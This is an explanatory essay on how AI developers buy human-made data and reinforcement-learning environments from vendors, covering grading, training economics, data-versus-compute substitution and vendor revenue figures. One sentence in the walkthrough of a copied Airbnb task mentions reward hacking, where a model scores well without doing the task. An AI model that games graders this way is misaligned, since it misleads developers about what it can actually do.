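# What AI developers' spending on human data and training environments says about the data bottleneck

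## What AI developers buy from data and environment vendors

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build a large language model in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large share of the public internet. During post-training, the developer trains it further to answer questions, fix code or operate software. Unlike pre-training text, which mostly existed already, most post-training material has to be created. Since 2024, developers have paid outside firms (vendors) fast-growing sums to create it.

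Vendors sell human data and reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Human data is training or evaluation material that people are paid to make, such as a ranked pair of chatbot answers. An RL environment is a software setting in which a model acts and receives a score, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a full replica of a travel site. People disagree about what the growth of this market implies for AI progress, and they can easily misunderstand each other because the products are so different.

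### Comparisons, demonstrations and scoring guides

The oldest product is the comparison, in which a contractor reads two answers that a model gave to the same question and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these marks, then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Scale AI, for years one of the largest vendors, still lists it among its products. Demonstrations are simpler. A person writes the answer or does the job, and the model learns to imitate the result. Demonstrations can also be recordings of work on a computer. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a catalogue of ready-made datasets, includes step-by-step recordings of professionals using desktop office software.

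Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the work of making this material began moving in about 2024 from low-skilled crowd workers to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Foody has a commercial interest in saying this, because he sells access to such people, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), who are outside analysts, give much the same account in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They report that doctors define the medical tasks and lawyers the legal ones, and that contractors also write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt.

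A legal memo is harder to score than a mathematics problem because it has no set answer that a program can compare. An expert therefore writes a rubric, which breaks "a good memo" into small statements that are either true or false of the answer, and a model checks each answer against them. Passing is difficult if every statement must be true. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper from the vendor Surge AI, the strongest model passed 40.4% of the tasks under this rule. The rubric also shows which requirements the model missed, which is more useful for training than a fail alone.

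### One task, from order to training run

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the set of actions a model can take plus whatever determines their effects, such as files, a database or a simulated application. Each task in an environment consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program, or a model with a scoring guide, that scores the attempt. Their examples of environments include copies of Excel, a Bloomberg terminal and Airbnb. A copy of Excel might have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has just one.

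Some vendors invent whole companies. Turing has created a fictional pillow manufacturer with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*. Real companies also supply raw material. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* describes a market for emails, code and chat messages from start-ups that have shut down.

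A developer might order a copy of Airbnb after noticing that its model does poorly on booking sites. The vendor's programmers rebuild the pages and filters and fill them with invented listings, so that the same search always returns the same flats. Someone then writes a task, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for four nights in May. The vendor controls the database and so knows the right answer, and the grader only has to compare the model's answer with it. If the task were to book the flat, the grader would check whether the right booking had appeared in the database. REAL, a public benchmark that includes a copy of Airbnb, grades tasks in roughly the same way. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), it uses a program to check what changed on the site when the task is an action, and a model to judge the answer when the task is a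 question. The vendor also has to find and fix ways to score well without doing the task (reward hacking), which takes many rounds.

The developer then starts many identical copies of the site and runs the model in them. In each copy, the model receives the instruction and a structured description of the page, outputs an action such as a click or typed text, receives the changed page, and repeats this until it gives an answer. It attempts each task several times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training loop for simulated office software with 8 attempts at each of 256 tasks per round, or 2,048 attempts for each update of the model. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In one attempt it sets the bedroom filter and sorts by price, and in another it leaves out the dates.

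Say that 4 attempts out of 16 find the right flat. The grader gives those a score of 1 and the others 0. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less probable. Attempts that forget the dates keep failing, in this task and in hundreds like it, so the model becomes less likely to forget them even though nobody points out the mistake.

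Surge AI has published details of one such run. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for looking up and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and the scoring guides. A typical criterion requires the answer to point out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The model's pass rate on 150 tasks kept out of training rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its pass rate also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, an outside test of long jobs across 32 software applications, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond the fictional shop.

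Surge AI attributes the improvement to the quality and realism of expert-made material, but it sells environments, so its explanation should be treated with some caution. Mehta and colleagues did not compare their tasks with synthetic ones, an experiment they list as future work. The run is decent evidence that an environment of the kind vendors sell can improve a model, but it does not show whether people had to write that environment.

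### Why a task must sometimes fail

If all 16 attempts in the Lisbon flat example succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't move. The same thing happens if all 16 fail. Either way, the developer has paid for the task and the computing power without improving the model. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards tasks that the model always or never solves and draws more until the batch is full. The number of always-solved tasks kept rising during training, so the problem grows as the model improves.

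Tasks near the extremes are expensive even when they aren't useless. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the expected number of attempts before the developer has seen at least one success and one failure, where $p$ is the chance that any one attempt succeeds:

$$E[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The answer is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, about 50 at 2%, and 128 at one success in 128.

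This helps explain why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With only 16 attempts, a model that solves a task 2% of the time has a nearly three in four chance of failing every time. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible, and one founder would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee thought it sensible to buy a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since tasks at 0% can become solvable later in the training run.

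A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The formula doesn't explain that cutoff, since a task at 70% needs fewer than 4 attempts. Presumably the model has little left to learn from the task, and harder tasks make better use of the computing power.

All of this assumes pass-or-fail scores. Mehta and colleagues instead rewarded the share of lines in the scoring guide that an answer satisfied. A model can then still learn from a task that no attempt fully passes, as long as some attempts satisfy more lines than others. This is one reason a detailed scoring guide is worth buying.

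A task's pass rate depends on which model attempts it, so Turing, a vendor, offers measured difficulty "per task and model" on its product page, *Agentic Environments*. When a better model arrives, tasks that suited the old one start to become too easy, and the developer needs new ones. The environment the tasks run in can last longer. Kourabi and Patel describe copied websites as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models.

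### How Epoch AI gathered its evidence

Much of the public knowledge about these requirements comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. They held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more, and another four people checked the piece without adding to it. The 18 contributors worked at environment start-ups, leading AI developers and "neolabs" (younger and smaller developers such as Cursor). Barber and Denain keep them anonymous and don't say how many came from each group. Epoch AI published the piece in a newsletter that it describes as more opinionated and informal than its other work. For a secretive trade, this is good evidence about practices but rather weaker evidence about quantities, particularly where the person answering has environments to sell.

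Developers can use an environment to train a model or to benchmark it, which means measuring what it can do. If they bought environments mainly for benchmarking, the spending would be weak evidence of a shortage of training material. Barber and Denain report that training is the main use, and an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarking. The ratio is less credible than the claim that training is the main use, though a founder said it would be hard to tell how far customers use his firm's environments for RL and how far to generate demonstrations.

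### Who sells and who buys

The older annotation firms, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Mercor, have moved into environments. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's head of product for this area said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These firms can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it.

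Specialised start-ups also sell to AI developers. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. New ones keep appearing. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco firm that builds simulated jobs for AI agents. Software companies are a less visible source. A firm like Salesforce knows its own product better than anyone copying it. Barber and Denain think companies that partner with AI developers, such as Shopify and Stripe with OpenAI, probably help build environments or tasks, but don't know on what terms. Developers also build many environments and tasks themselves, which vendors' sales don't include.

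Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and that OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American firms that sell to Chinese developers. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor also sells to application companies and the Fortune 500. But developers of foundation models provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

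### Two readings of the spending

A data bottleneck exists when spending a dollar on more or better training material would raise a model's capability more than spending it on computing power. The question is whether spending on vendors shows that such a bottleneck exists and that AI systems cannot relieve it by making the material themselves.

On the persistent-scarcity reading, spending grows because automation is failing to replace human-made data. Foody holds a commercial version of this view, that demand for specialised human knowledge compounds as models become more capable. On the transition reading, spending grows only until automation takes over. ChinaTalk leans towards this reading, expecting a vendor's slide-making environment to lose its value once a developer can have a strong model build one instead. Working examples of such automation exist. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning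 via Recreated Websites* (2026) presents a pipeline that produced 149 synthetic websites with 7,400 tasks, and *WebHarbor* (2026) gives an AI agent written instructions for designing tasks and checks on a copied site.

Both readings accept that people do much of the work today, but they disagree about how demand for those people will change as models improve. The answer may differ by type of work. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that filtered 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 usable coding tasks, but they also report that people still wrote most scoring guides. Automation may be spreading to work that no simple program can check. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), Paper Instruments' account of its own training, describes using synthetic tasks in finance, law and consulting. A developer could be paying lawyers for scoring guides because nothing else is good enough yet,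 and paying for copied websites only until its next model can build them.

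## What a rise in spending can and cannot show

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it can rise whether tasks become scarcer or cheaper. If a developer pays vendors $20 million for tasks in one year and $40 million in the next, it may be paying twice as much for the same number of tasks because they have become scarce, or buying several times as many because they have become cheap.

### Two ways to reach $40 million

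In the first year, the developer buys 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Pay to people makes up 90% of the cost, or $18 million, and computing and software make up the rest. AI systems then take over part of the work, and the price halves. At $1,000 a task, the developer finds many more uses for tasks and buys 40,000, for $40 million. People receive 60% of that, or $24 million. Total pay has risen by a third, even though automation has cut pay per task from $1,800 to $600.

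If the price had doubled because experts were hard to find, the developer could also have spent $40 million, on the same 10,000 tasks.

| | First year | Second year, with automation | Second year, with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Price per task | $2,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Spending | $20M | $40M | $40M |
| Human share of cost | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Pay to people | $18M | $24M | $36M |

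Vendors' revenue doubles and pay to people rises in both versions of the second year, so neither increase shows that automation is failing.

The effect of automation depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. If the developer had bought 20,000 tasks at $1,000 each, spending would have stayed at $20 million and pay to people would have dropped to $12 million. At 30,000 tasks, pay would have been unchanged at $18 million. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is 2 in the example because halving the price multiplies demand by $2^2$, or four.

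Total spending on an input can plausibly rise when its price falls, an effect economists call a Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this effect for the use of AI models, not for training tasks. In its analysis, when running an AI model becomes cheaper, firms that build AI agents redesign them to reason for longer and use more tools, and total spending on computing rises. Similarly, a developer that ordered only programming tasks at $2,000 each might also order accounting and logistics tasks at $1,000. But the paper's result is theoretical, and buyers of training tasks may respond less strongly.

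To tell the cases apart, one has to separate price from quantity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do this for AI research budgets with a simple identity, in which growth rates are changes in logarithms:

$$g_{\text{spending}} = g_{\text{price}} + g_{\text{quantity}}$$

In the automation example, the price term is −0.69 and the quantity term is +1.39, so spending grows by 0.69, which is a doubling. Anyone who has spending figures and a price index can work out the quantity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made index suits AI research, since the price of computing falls quickly and wages don't. They also found very few estimates of what developers spend on data.

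Even a list of prices per task would need careful interpretation, because the tasks change. Suppose that last year the developer bought 8,000 easy tasks at $500 each and 2,000 hard ones at $5,000 each, an average of $1,400. This year its own models write the easy tasks, and it buys 4,000 hard ones at $4,000 each. The average price has nearly tripled, although hard tasks have become 20% cheaper. The argument depends on the quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a unit of data of constant difficulty and reliability, and that has fallen in this example.

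### Data spending relative to computing

A doubling of data spending is weaker evidence of a data bottleneck if spending on computing has quadrupled in the same period. Comparing the two requires an assumption about how easily one can replace the other. A developer might reach the same capability by buying 4,000 tasks and running 16 attempts at each, or by buying 2,000 tasks and running 50 attempts at each. The smaller set saves money on tasks but uses more computing power, and at some point the model stops learning from extra attempts at the same tasks.

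The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much a developer shifts between data and computing when their relative price changes. If data becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, the developer lowers its ratio of data to computing by σ percent. At σ = 0, the developer uses the two in fixed proportion whatever they cost. A large σ means the developer can easily replace whichever becomes more expensive with the other.

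Economists often assume that σ is the same at every scale, which gives the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left(a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,D^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's capability, $K$ is the amount of computing power and $D$ is the amount of data. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, represents how much computing power matters relative to data. Its value depends on the units and the training method.

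To get from this function to a budget, compare what one more unit of each input adds to capability:

$$\frac{\partial Y/\partial D}{\partial Y/\partial K} = \frac{1-a}{a}\left(\frac{K}{D}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

A developer that wants the most capability for its money keeps adjusting its purchases until this ratio equals the ratio of the prices, $p_D/p_K$. If one more unit of data costs three times as much as one more unit of computing, it should also add three times as much. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the quantities gives

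$$\frac{D}{K} = \left(\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{p_D}{p_K}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

and multiplying both sides by $p_D/p_K$ turns quantities into spending:

$$\frac{p_D D}{p_K K} = \left(\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{p_D}{p_K}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

The left side is the dollars spent on data per dollar spent on computing. When data becomes more expensive relative to computing, the developer buys less of it but pays more for each unit, and the exponent $1-\sigma$ determines which effect is larger. If σ is below 1, the higher price outweighs the smaller quantity and the spending ratio rises. If σ is above 1, the ratio falls, and at exactly 1 the two effects cancel out.

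As an illustration, take a developer that starts by spending 10 cents on data for each dollar of computing. (With a starting price ratio of 1, this requires $a$ to be about 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 in the three rows.)

| σ | Data becomes four times as expensive relative to computing | Data becomes four times as cheap relative to computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
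| 2 | 2.5 cents | 40 cents |

So a rise from 10 to 20 cents could mean that data has become four times as expensive in relative terms and σ is 0.5, or equally that data has become half as expensive and σ is 2. The weight $a$ could also have changed. If σ is 1, a fall in $a$ from 0.91 to 0.83 doubles the ratio at constant prices, and a new training method that makes better use of tasks might have that effect.

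Data's share of the budget can rise even while automation is making tasks cheaper, because the share depends on the price of tasks relative to computing. If automation halves the price of tasks while computing becomes eight times cheaper, tasks become four times as expensive relative to computing, and at σ = 0.5 data's share goes up. A rising share is therefore weak evidence for the persistent-scarcity reading unless one also knows how task prices have moved.

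In the $40 million example, the implied σ depends on how much the developer spends on computing. Suppose it spent $200 million on computing in the first year, so that it spent 10 cents on data per dollar spent on computing, and that the price of computing stays the same. If it spends $200 million on computing again in the second year, the ratio doubles to 20 cents after the price of data halves, which implies σ = 2. If it spends $800 million instead, the ratio falls to 5 cents. The developer has then quadrupled both inputs despite the change in relative prices, as it would at σ = 0.

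Better algorithms have much the same effect as cheaper data. If a new method lets a model learn four times as much from each task, the effective price of data falls to a quarter, and at σ = 0.5 the spending ratio halves. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier arguments that most algorithmic progress has saved data in this way, which would make a data bottleneck unlikely. They also cite predictions that shortages of high-quality data will hold capabilities back, and they don't choose between the two views.

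### People or AI systems as makers of data

Besides deciding how much data to buy, a developer or its vendor decides who makes it. The same formula applies one level down, with human work and automated work as the inputs and data as the output:

$$\frac{\text{pay to people}}{\text{cost of automated work}} = \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{\tau}\left(\frac{w}{m}\right)^{1-\tau}$$

Here τ is the elasticity of substitution between human and automated work, $b$ is the weight of human work, $w$ is its price and $m$ is the price of automated work. As AI systems improve, $m$ falls. People's share of the cost then shrinks if τ is above 1 but grows if τ is below 1, because the steps that still need people come to account for most of the cost.

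The figures in the opening example fit a τ of about 1.6. At that value, if wages stayed the same and automated work became about 21 times cheaper, a task would cost half as much and the human share would fall from 90% to 60%. In this set-up, total pay to people rises whenever the price elasticity of demand is greater than τ. The example used an elasticity of 2, so pay rose. With an elasticity of 1.6, the developer would have bought 30,000 tasks and pay would have stayed at $18 million.

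*Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, a 2026 paper, models the same two forces in the labour market. Cheaper AI leads firms to replace workers, but it also makes the remaining workers more productive and so raises demand for them. The model's elasticity of substitution between AI and labour ranges from 0.8 to 1.6. This range is based on indirect evidence about which occupations AI affects in Latin America, so it is no guide to the making of training tasks. Because it includes values both below and above 1, it also leaves open whether the workers' share of the cost rises or falls as AI gets cheaper.

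People and machines may be poor substitutes for each other in this work because each task has several parts and needs all of them. An AI system can fill the database of a copied travel site in minutes, but a task built on it is useless until someone has checked that the grader accepts correct answers. The human work in the original $2,000 task costs $1,800, so if people still had to do all of it, the price could not fall below $1,800 even if the automated work were free. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in this way, with better technology both making each unit of computing do more research and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. In data production, the savings from making automated steps cheaper soon reach a limit. For the price to keep falling, AI systems must take over steps that people now do, such as writing scoring guides.

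People might also keep part of the work permanently. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. If so, the human share of the cost would fall and then level off above zero, which is neither persistent scarcity nor a complete transition.

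The study's own figures limit how widely this argument applies. It covered visual tasks, such as checking luggage. For single firms, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the labour cost of these tasks, mostly through partial automation. If one system served the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation, because so many users would share the fixed cost. A developer that needs a hundred thousand coding tasks can spread the cost of an automated pipeline across them, but one that needs 300 tasks in a rare medical specialty has too few to do this, so people would probably keep that work longer.

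Automation also moves spending from data vendors to computing power. When a developer has its own models write tasks instead of buying them, its accounts will probably record the expense as computing. As automated data production rises, data's recorded share of the budget could therefore fall even while the developer uses more data than ever.

### Shortages that money cannot relieve

Suppose data is a bottleneck in the sense that an extra dollar brings a larger return when spent on data than on computing. A developer that noticed this would move money to data until the advantage disappeared. So if developers judge the returns correctly and can buy as much data as they like, no such bottleneck will remain, however large their data budgets are.

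Cunningham and colleagues derive a related result. If a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input (assuming that doubling all inputs doubles output). For a developer that spends $1 billion on computing and $100 million on data, 1% more data costs $1 million and adds about 0.09% to output, while 1% more computing costs $10 million and adds about 0.91%. An extra dollar spent on either input therefore adds the same amount of output. Data's small share of the budget doesn't make it unimportant, nor would a large share make it a bottleneck. When firms misjudge the returns, as they may well do with new training methods, the shares reflect only what they believe the returns to be.

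A bottleneck can last if something other than money limits the supply of data. There may be too few specialists with time to spare, or a vendor may need months to find the flaws in a new kind of grader. Suppose the developer in the last example doubles its computing to $2 billion and wants to double its data too, but vendors can supply no more than before. At σ = 0.5, one more dollar of data at the old price would now be worth four times as much as one more dollar of computing. Yet data spending is still $100 million, so it has fallen from 10 cents per dollar of computing to 5. Someone looking only at spending would conclude that data had become less important, even though it had become scarcer relative to computing.

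If vendors keep their prices fixed and make customers wait, the shortage appears as delays. If they sell to the highest bidder, the price can rise fourfold before the developer buys less, and data spending reaches $400 million for the same number of tasks.

Most supplies lie somewhere between fixed and unlimited. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses a supply curve for computing that works for any input that is hard to expand:

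$$X = \kappa\,p^{\eta}$$

$X$ is the quantity supplied, $p$ the price, κ a scale factor and η the elasticity of supply. If spending on experts' tasks doubles because demand has grown and η is 0.25, the price rises by 74% and the quantity by only 15%. If η is 4, the price rises by 15% and the quantity by 74%. A vendor's revenue is the same in both cases, but the developer gets about 50% more tasks in the second.

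Average spending is an equally poor guide to the value of the next task. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) stress in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the value of data depends on what the buyer already has. A developer that has bought 5,000 contract-review tasks at $2,000 each gains little from one more, but its first few hundred tasks in hospital pharmacy might be worth far more than their price. The developer knows roughly how much each set improved its model, while outsiders see only its total spending.

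Several buyers can also use the same data, so a vendor that sells one environment to three developers earns three times the revenue without tripling the human work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences for existing collections were non-exclusive, though made-to-order tasks may have stricter terms. Total spending on ready-made datasets is therefore a poor measure of how much data people have produced.

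### Estimates of how well computing replaces data

Li and colleagues published one estimate of how well computing can substitute for data. They trained an image-recognition model further under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty, and recorded its errors at different lengths of training. They then fitted a formula to the results and used it to calculate the elasticity of substitution between the amount of data and the number of training steps. The elasticity was 0.982 for telling two classes of image apart, 0.758 for 100 classes and 0.668 for 1,000 classes. The last figure is an extrapolation, because they tested at most 500 classes. By these estimates, computing replaces data less well as the problem becomes harder.

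The trend is more informative than the level, because Li and colleagues chose a formula that only allows values between 0 and 1. Anyone who works from the usual scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its inputs grow, has the same difficulty. Take the common form in which $L$ is the error, $E$ a floor that no amount of training removes, and $A$, $B$ and φ are constants:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{K^{\varphi}} + \frac{B}{D^{\varphi}}$$

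The elasticity of substitution is then $1/(1+\varphi)$, which is below 1 for any positive φ. As computing grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the third stays the same until the developer finds more data. Zhang and Zhang use this reasoning to set σ at about 0.83 in their model, a value they chose rather than estimated. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical range of exponents for dataset size, which would put σ between 0.67 and 0.77 if computing had the same exponent.

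These figures come from image labels and pre-training text, where the developer collects a fixed stock of data beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a developer can use computing to make more attempts at a task or to write new tasks. Writing new tasks turns computing into a source of data. The scaling formula leaves out this possibility, which could push σ above 1. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that synthetic data can replace some real data, but not the diverse material that covers unusual cases. They write that the elasticities "remain empirically undetermined", and the company records needed to estimate them aren't public.

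There is more work on the related question of whether computing can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the production function above with research staff in place of data, and measured how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ = 2.58, which suggests that computing and staff can easily replace each other.

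Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. These experiments become more expensive as the leading models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all. Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, and they acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate.

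Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of σ for researchers and experiments, though inputs elsewhere in the economy often replace each other poorly. This is only a weak reason to lean towards a σ below 1 for data too, because computing can produce data, while few other inputs can produce each other.

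Whitfill and Wu's answer changed with the unit, which is a useful warning because a task is as ambiguous a unit as an amount of computing. Neither of their numbers applies to data, since a research team and a set of tasks do different things for a developer. Suppose the price of a task falls from $2,000 to $1,000, while the fraction of tasks at the right difficulty for the newest model falls from 60% to 15%. The price of a useful task then doubles, from about $3,300 to about $6,700, even though an analyst who counts all tasks would see data getting cheaper.

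Developers could produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. Developers could ask the same about data, but doubling might be too small a change. If data and computing each make up half the budget, doubling the data raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and few managers could tell which estimate was closer. Asking about ten times the data might work better, because output would rise by 82% at σ = 0.5 and by 333% at σ = 2.

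### What each reading predicts

The two readings differ most clearly over what happens to a single kind of work, such as writing scoring guides for legal memos, in the years after developers start to buy it. Totals across all kinds of work can't show this. If developers need one new kind of work each year and automation takes three years to reach it, people are always doing about three kinds. Their total pay could keep growing even though AI systems eventually take over every kind. If the delay shrinks to one year, people do only one kind at a time, and the transition reading becomes much more plausible. If the delay grows to six years, developers depend on people for longer each time, which fits the persistent-scarcity reading.

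Data's share of spending is the weakest of the four signs below, because whether it rises or falls depends on σ. The entries in that row assume σ is below 1, as most reasoning from scaling laws does.

| Sign | Persistent-scarcity reading | Transition reading | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data spending per dollar of computing | Rises and stays high as computing gets cheaper and data doesn't | May rise at first, then falls as automated production gets cheaper faster than computing | Developers may record the cost of generating their own tasks as computing; with σ above 1, cheaper data raises the ratio |
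| Quality-adjusted price | Stays level or rises | Falls for each kind of work | The average price can rise because developers stop buying easy tasks |
| Human share of cost | Stays high for each kind of work, years after developers first buy it | Falls for each kind of work, perhaps to a small remainder | New kinds of work can keep the overall share high |
| Time before AI systems take over a new kind of work | Stays long or grows | Shortens from one kind of work to the next | A vendor may call work automated while people still check most of it |

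## How much the vendors sell

The large vendors are private companies, so outsiders know their sales only from founders' posts, leaked documents and estimates. The figures also mix gross revenue, which is everything customers pay a vendor, with net revenue, which is what the vendor keeps after paying its contractors. In April 2026, Handshake, a recruitment site for students that had begun selling training data the year before, was making nearly $1 billion a year gross and nearly $300 million net from that business. The Information obtained these numbers, and 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) repeats them.

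Vendors' gross revenue is the right measure of AI developers' spending because it is what the developers pay. The gap between gross and net revenue is also useful because most of it is paid to people, and the persistent-scarcity and transition readings differ on what will happen to that pay.

A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be far higher than its revenue over the past year. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that Mercor ended 2025 at a run rate of $760 million, but the company sold less than half of that during the year.

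### Reported revenue, 2023 to 2026

The best figures are for Mercor, because The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on the company's financial documents. Many of the other figures are founders' claims. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Foody posted Mercor's latest run rate on X. He posted it on 10 November 2026, the day Mercor announced $750 million in new funding, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Ali Ansari, the founder of the vendor micro1, gave his company's figure to the Los Angeles Times for *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026). Founders have an obvious reason to publicise large numbers, though investors can usually check them.

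Some figures appear in several places but have one origin. The $500 million run rate for micro1 comes from one unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch, and Inc. Russia repeated it. Sacra's *micro1* gives the same number as an estimate. Mercor's run rate for September 2025 also comes from TechCrunch, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, has collected figures for Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and a smaller vendor, Invisible Technologies, but doesn't specify whether they are gross or net. No newer figures for those four seem to be public.

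| Vendor | Date | Revenue | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | about $870M | Full year, gross or net unclear | Origin unclear, Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | 2024 | over $1.2B | Full year, gross or net unclear | Origin unclear, Contrary Research |
| Invisible | 2024 | $134M | Full year, gross or net unclear | Origin unclear, Contrary Research |
| Turing | Early 2025 | about $300M | Run rate, gross or net unclear | Company claim, Contrary Research |
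| Mercor | End of 2023 | $1M | Run rate, probably gross | Estimate, Sacra |
| Mercor | End of 2024 | $34.6M | Run rate, probably gross | Estimate, Sacra |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100M | Gross run rate | Press report, SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | September 2025 | over $450M | Gross run rate | Press report, SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | End of 2025 | $760M | Gross run rate | Estimate, Sacra |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $361M | Gross, full year | Calculated from leaked documents, The Information |
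| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614M | Gross, half year | Leaked documents, The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2B | Gross run rate | Leaked documents, 茄子 |
| Mercor | October 2026 | $3B | Gross run rate | Company claim, NDTV |
| Handshake (AI only) | April 2026 | nearly $1B gross, nearly $300M net | Run rates | Leaked documents, 虎嗅网 |
| Handshake (AI only) | August 2026 | about $1B | Probably gross run rate | Company claim, 虎嗅网 |
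| micro1 | 2024 | $4M | Run rate, gross or net unclear | Company claim, Los Angeles Times |
| micro1 | December 2025 | over $100M | Run rate, probably gross | Origin unclear, Contrary Research |
| micro1 | February 2026 | $200M | Run rate, probably gross | Company claim, Los Angeles Times |
| micro1 | August 2026 | $500M gross, $150–200M net | Run rates | One unnamed source, Inc. Russia |
| micro1 | October 2026 | $1B | Run rate, probably gross | Estimate, Sacra |

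### Checking Mercor's numbers against each other

Mercor's $614 million for the first half of 2026 was 70% more than it took in during all of 2025, according to The Information. That implies about $361 million for 2025, which is close to the roughly $335 million obtained by joining the run rates in the table with straight lines. 茄子, summarising the same report in Chinese, describes the 70% as growth on a year earlier, which would mean that Mercor sold $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone. That can't be right if the run rates are even roughly correct, because Mercor's run rate was only about $450 million in September 2025, and six months at that rate would bring in $225 million.

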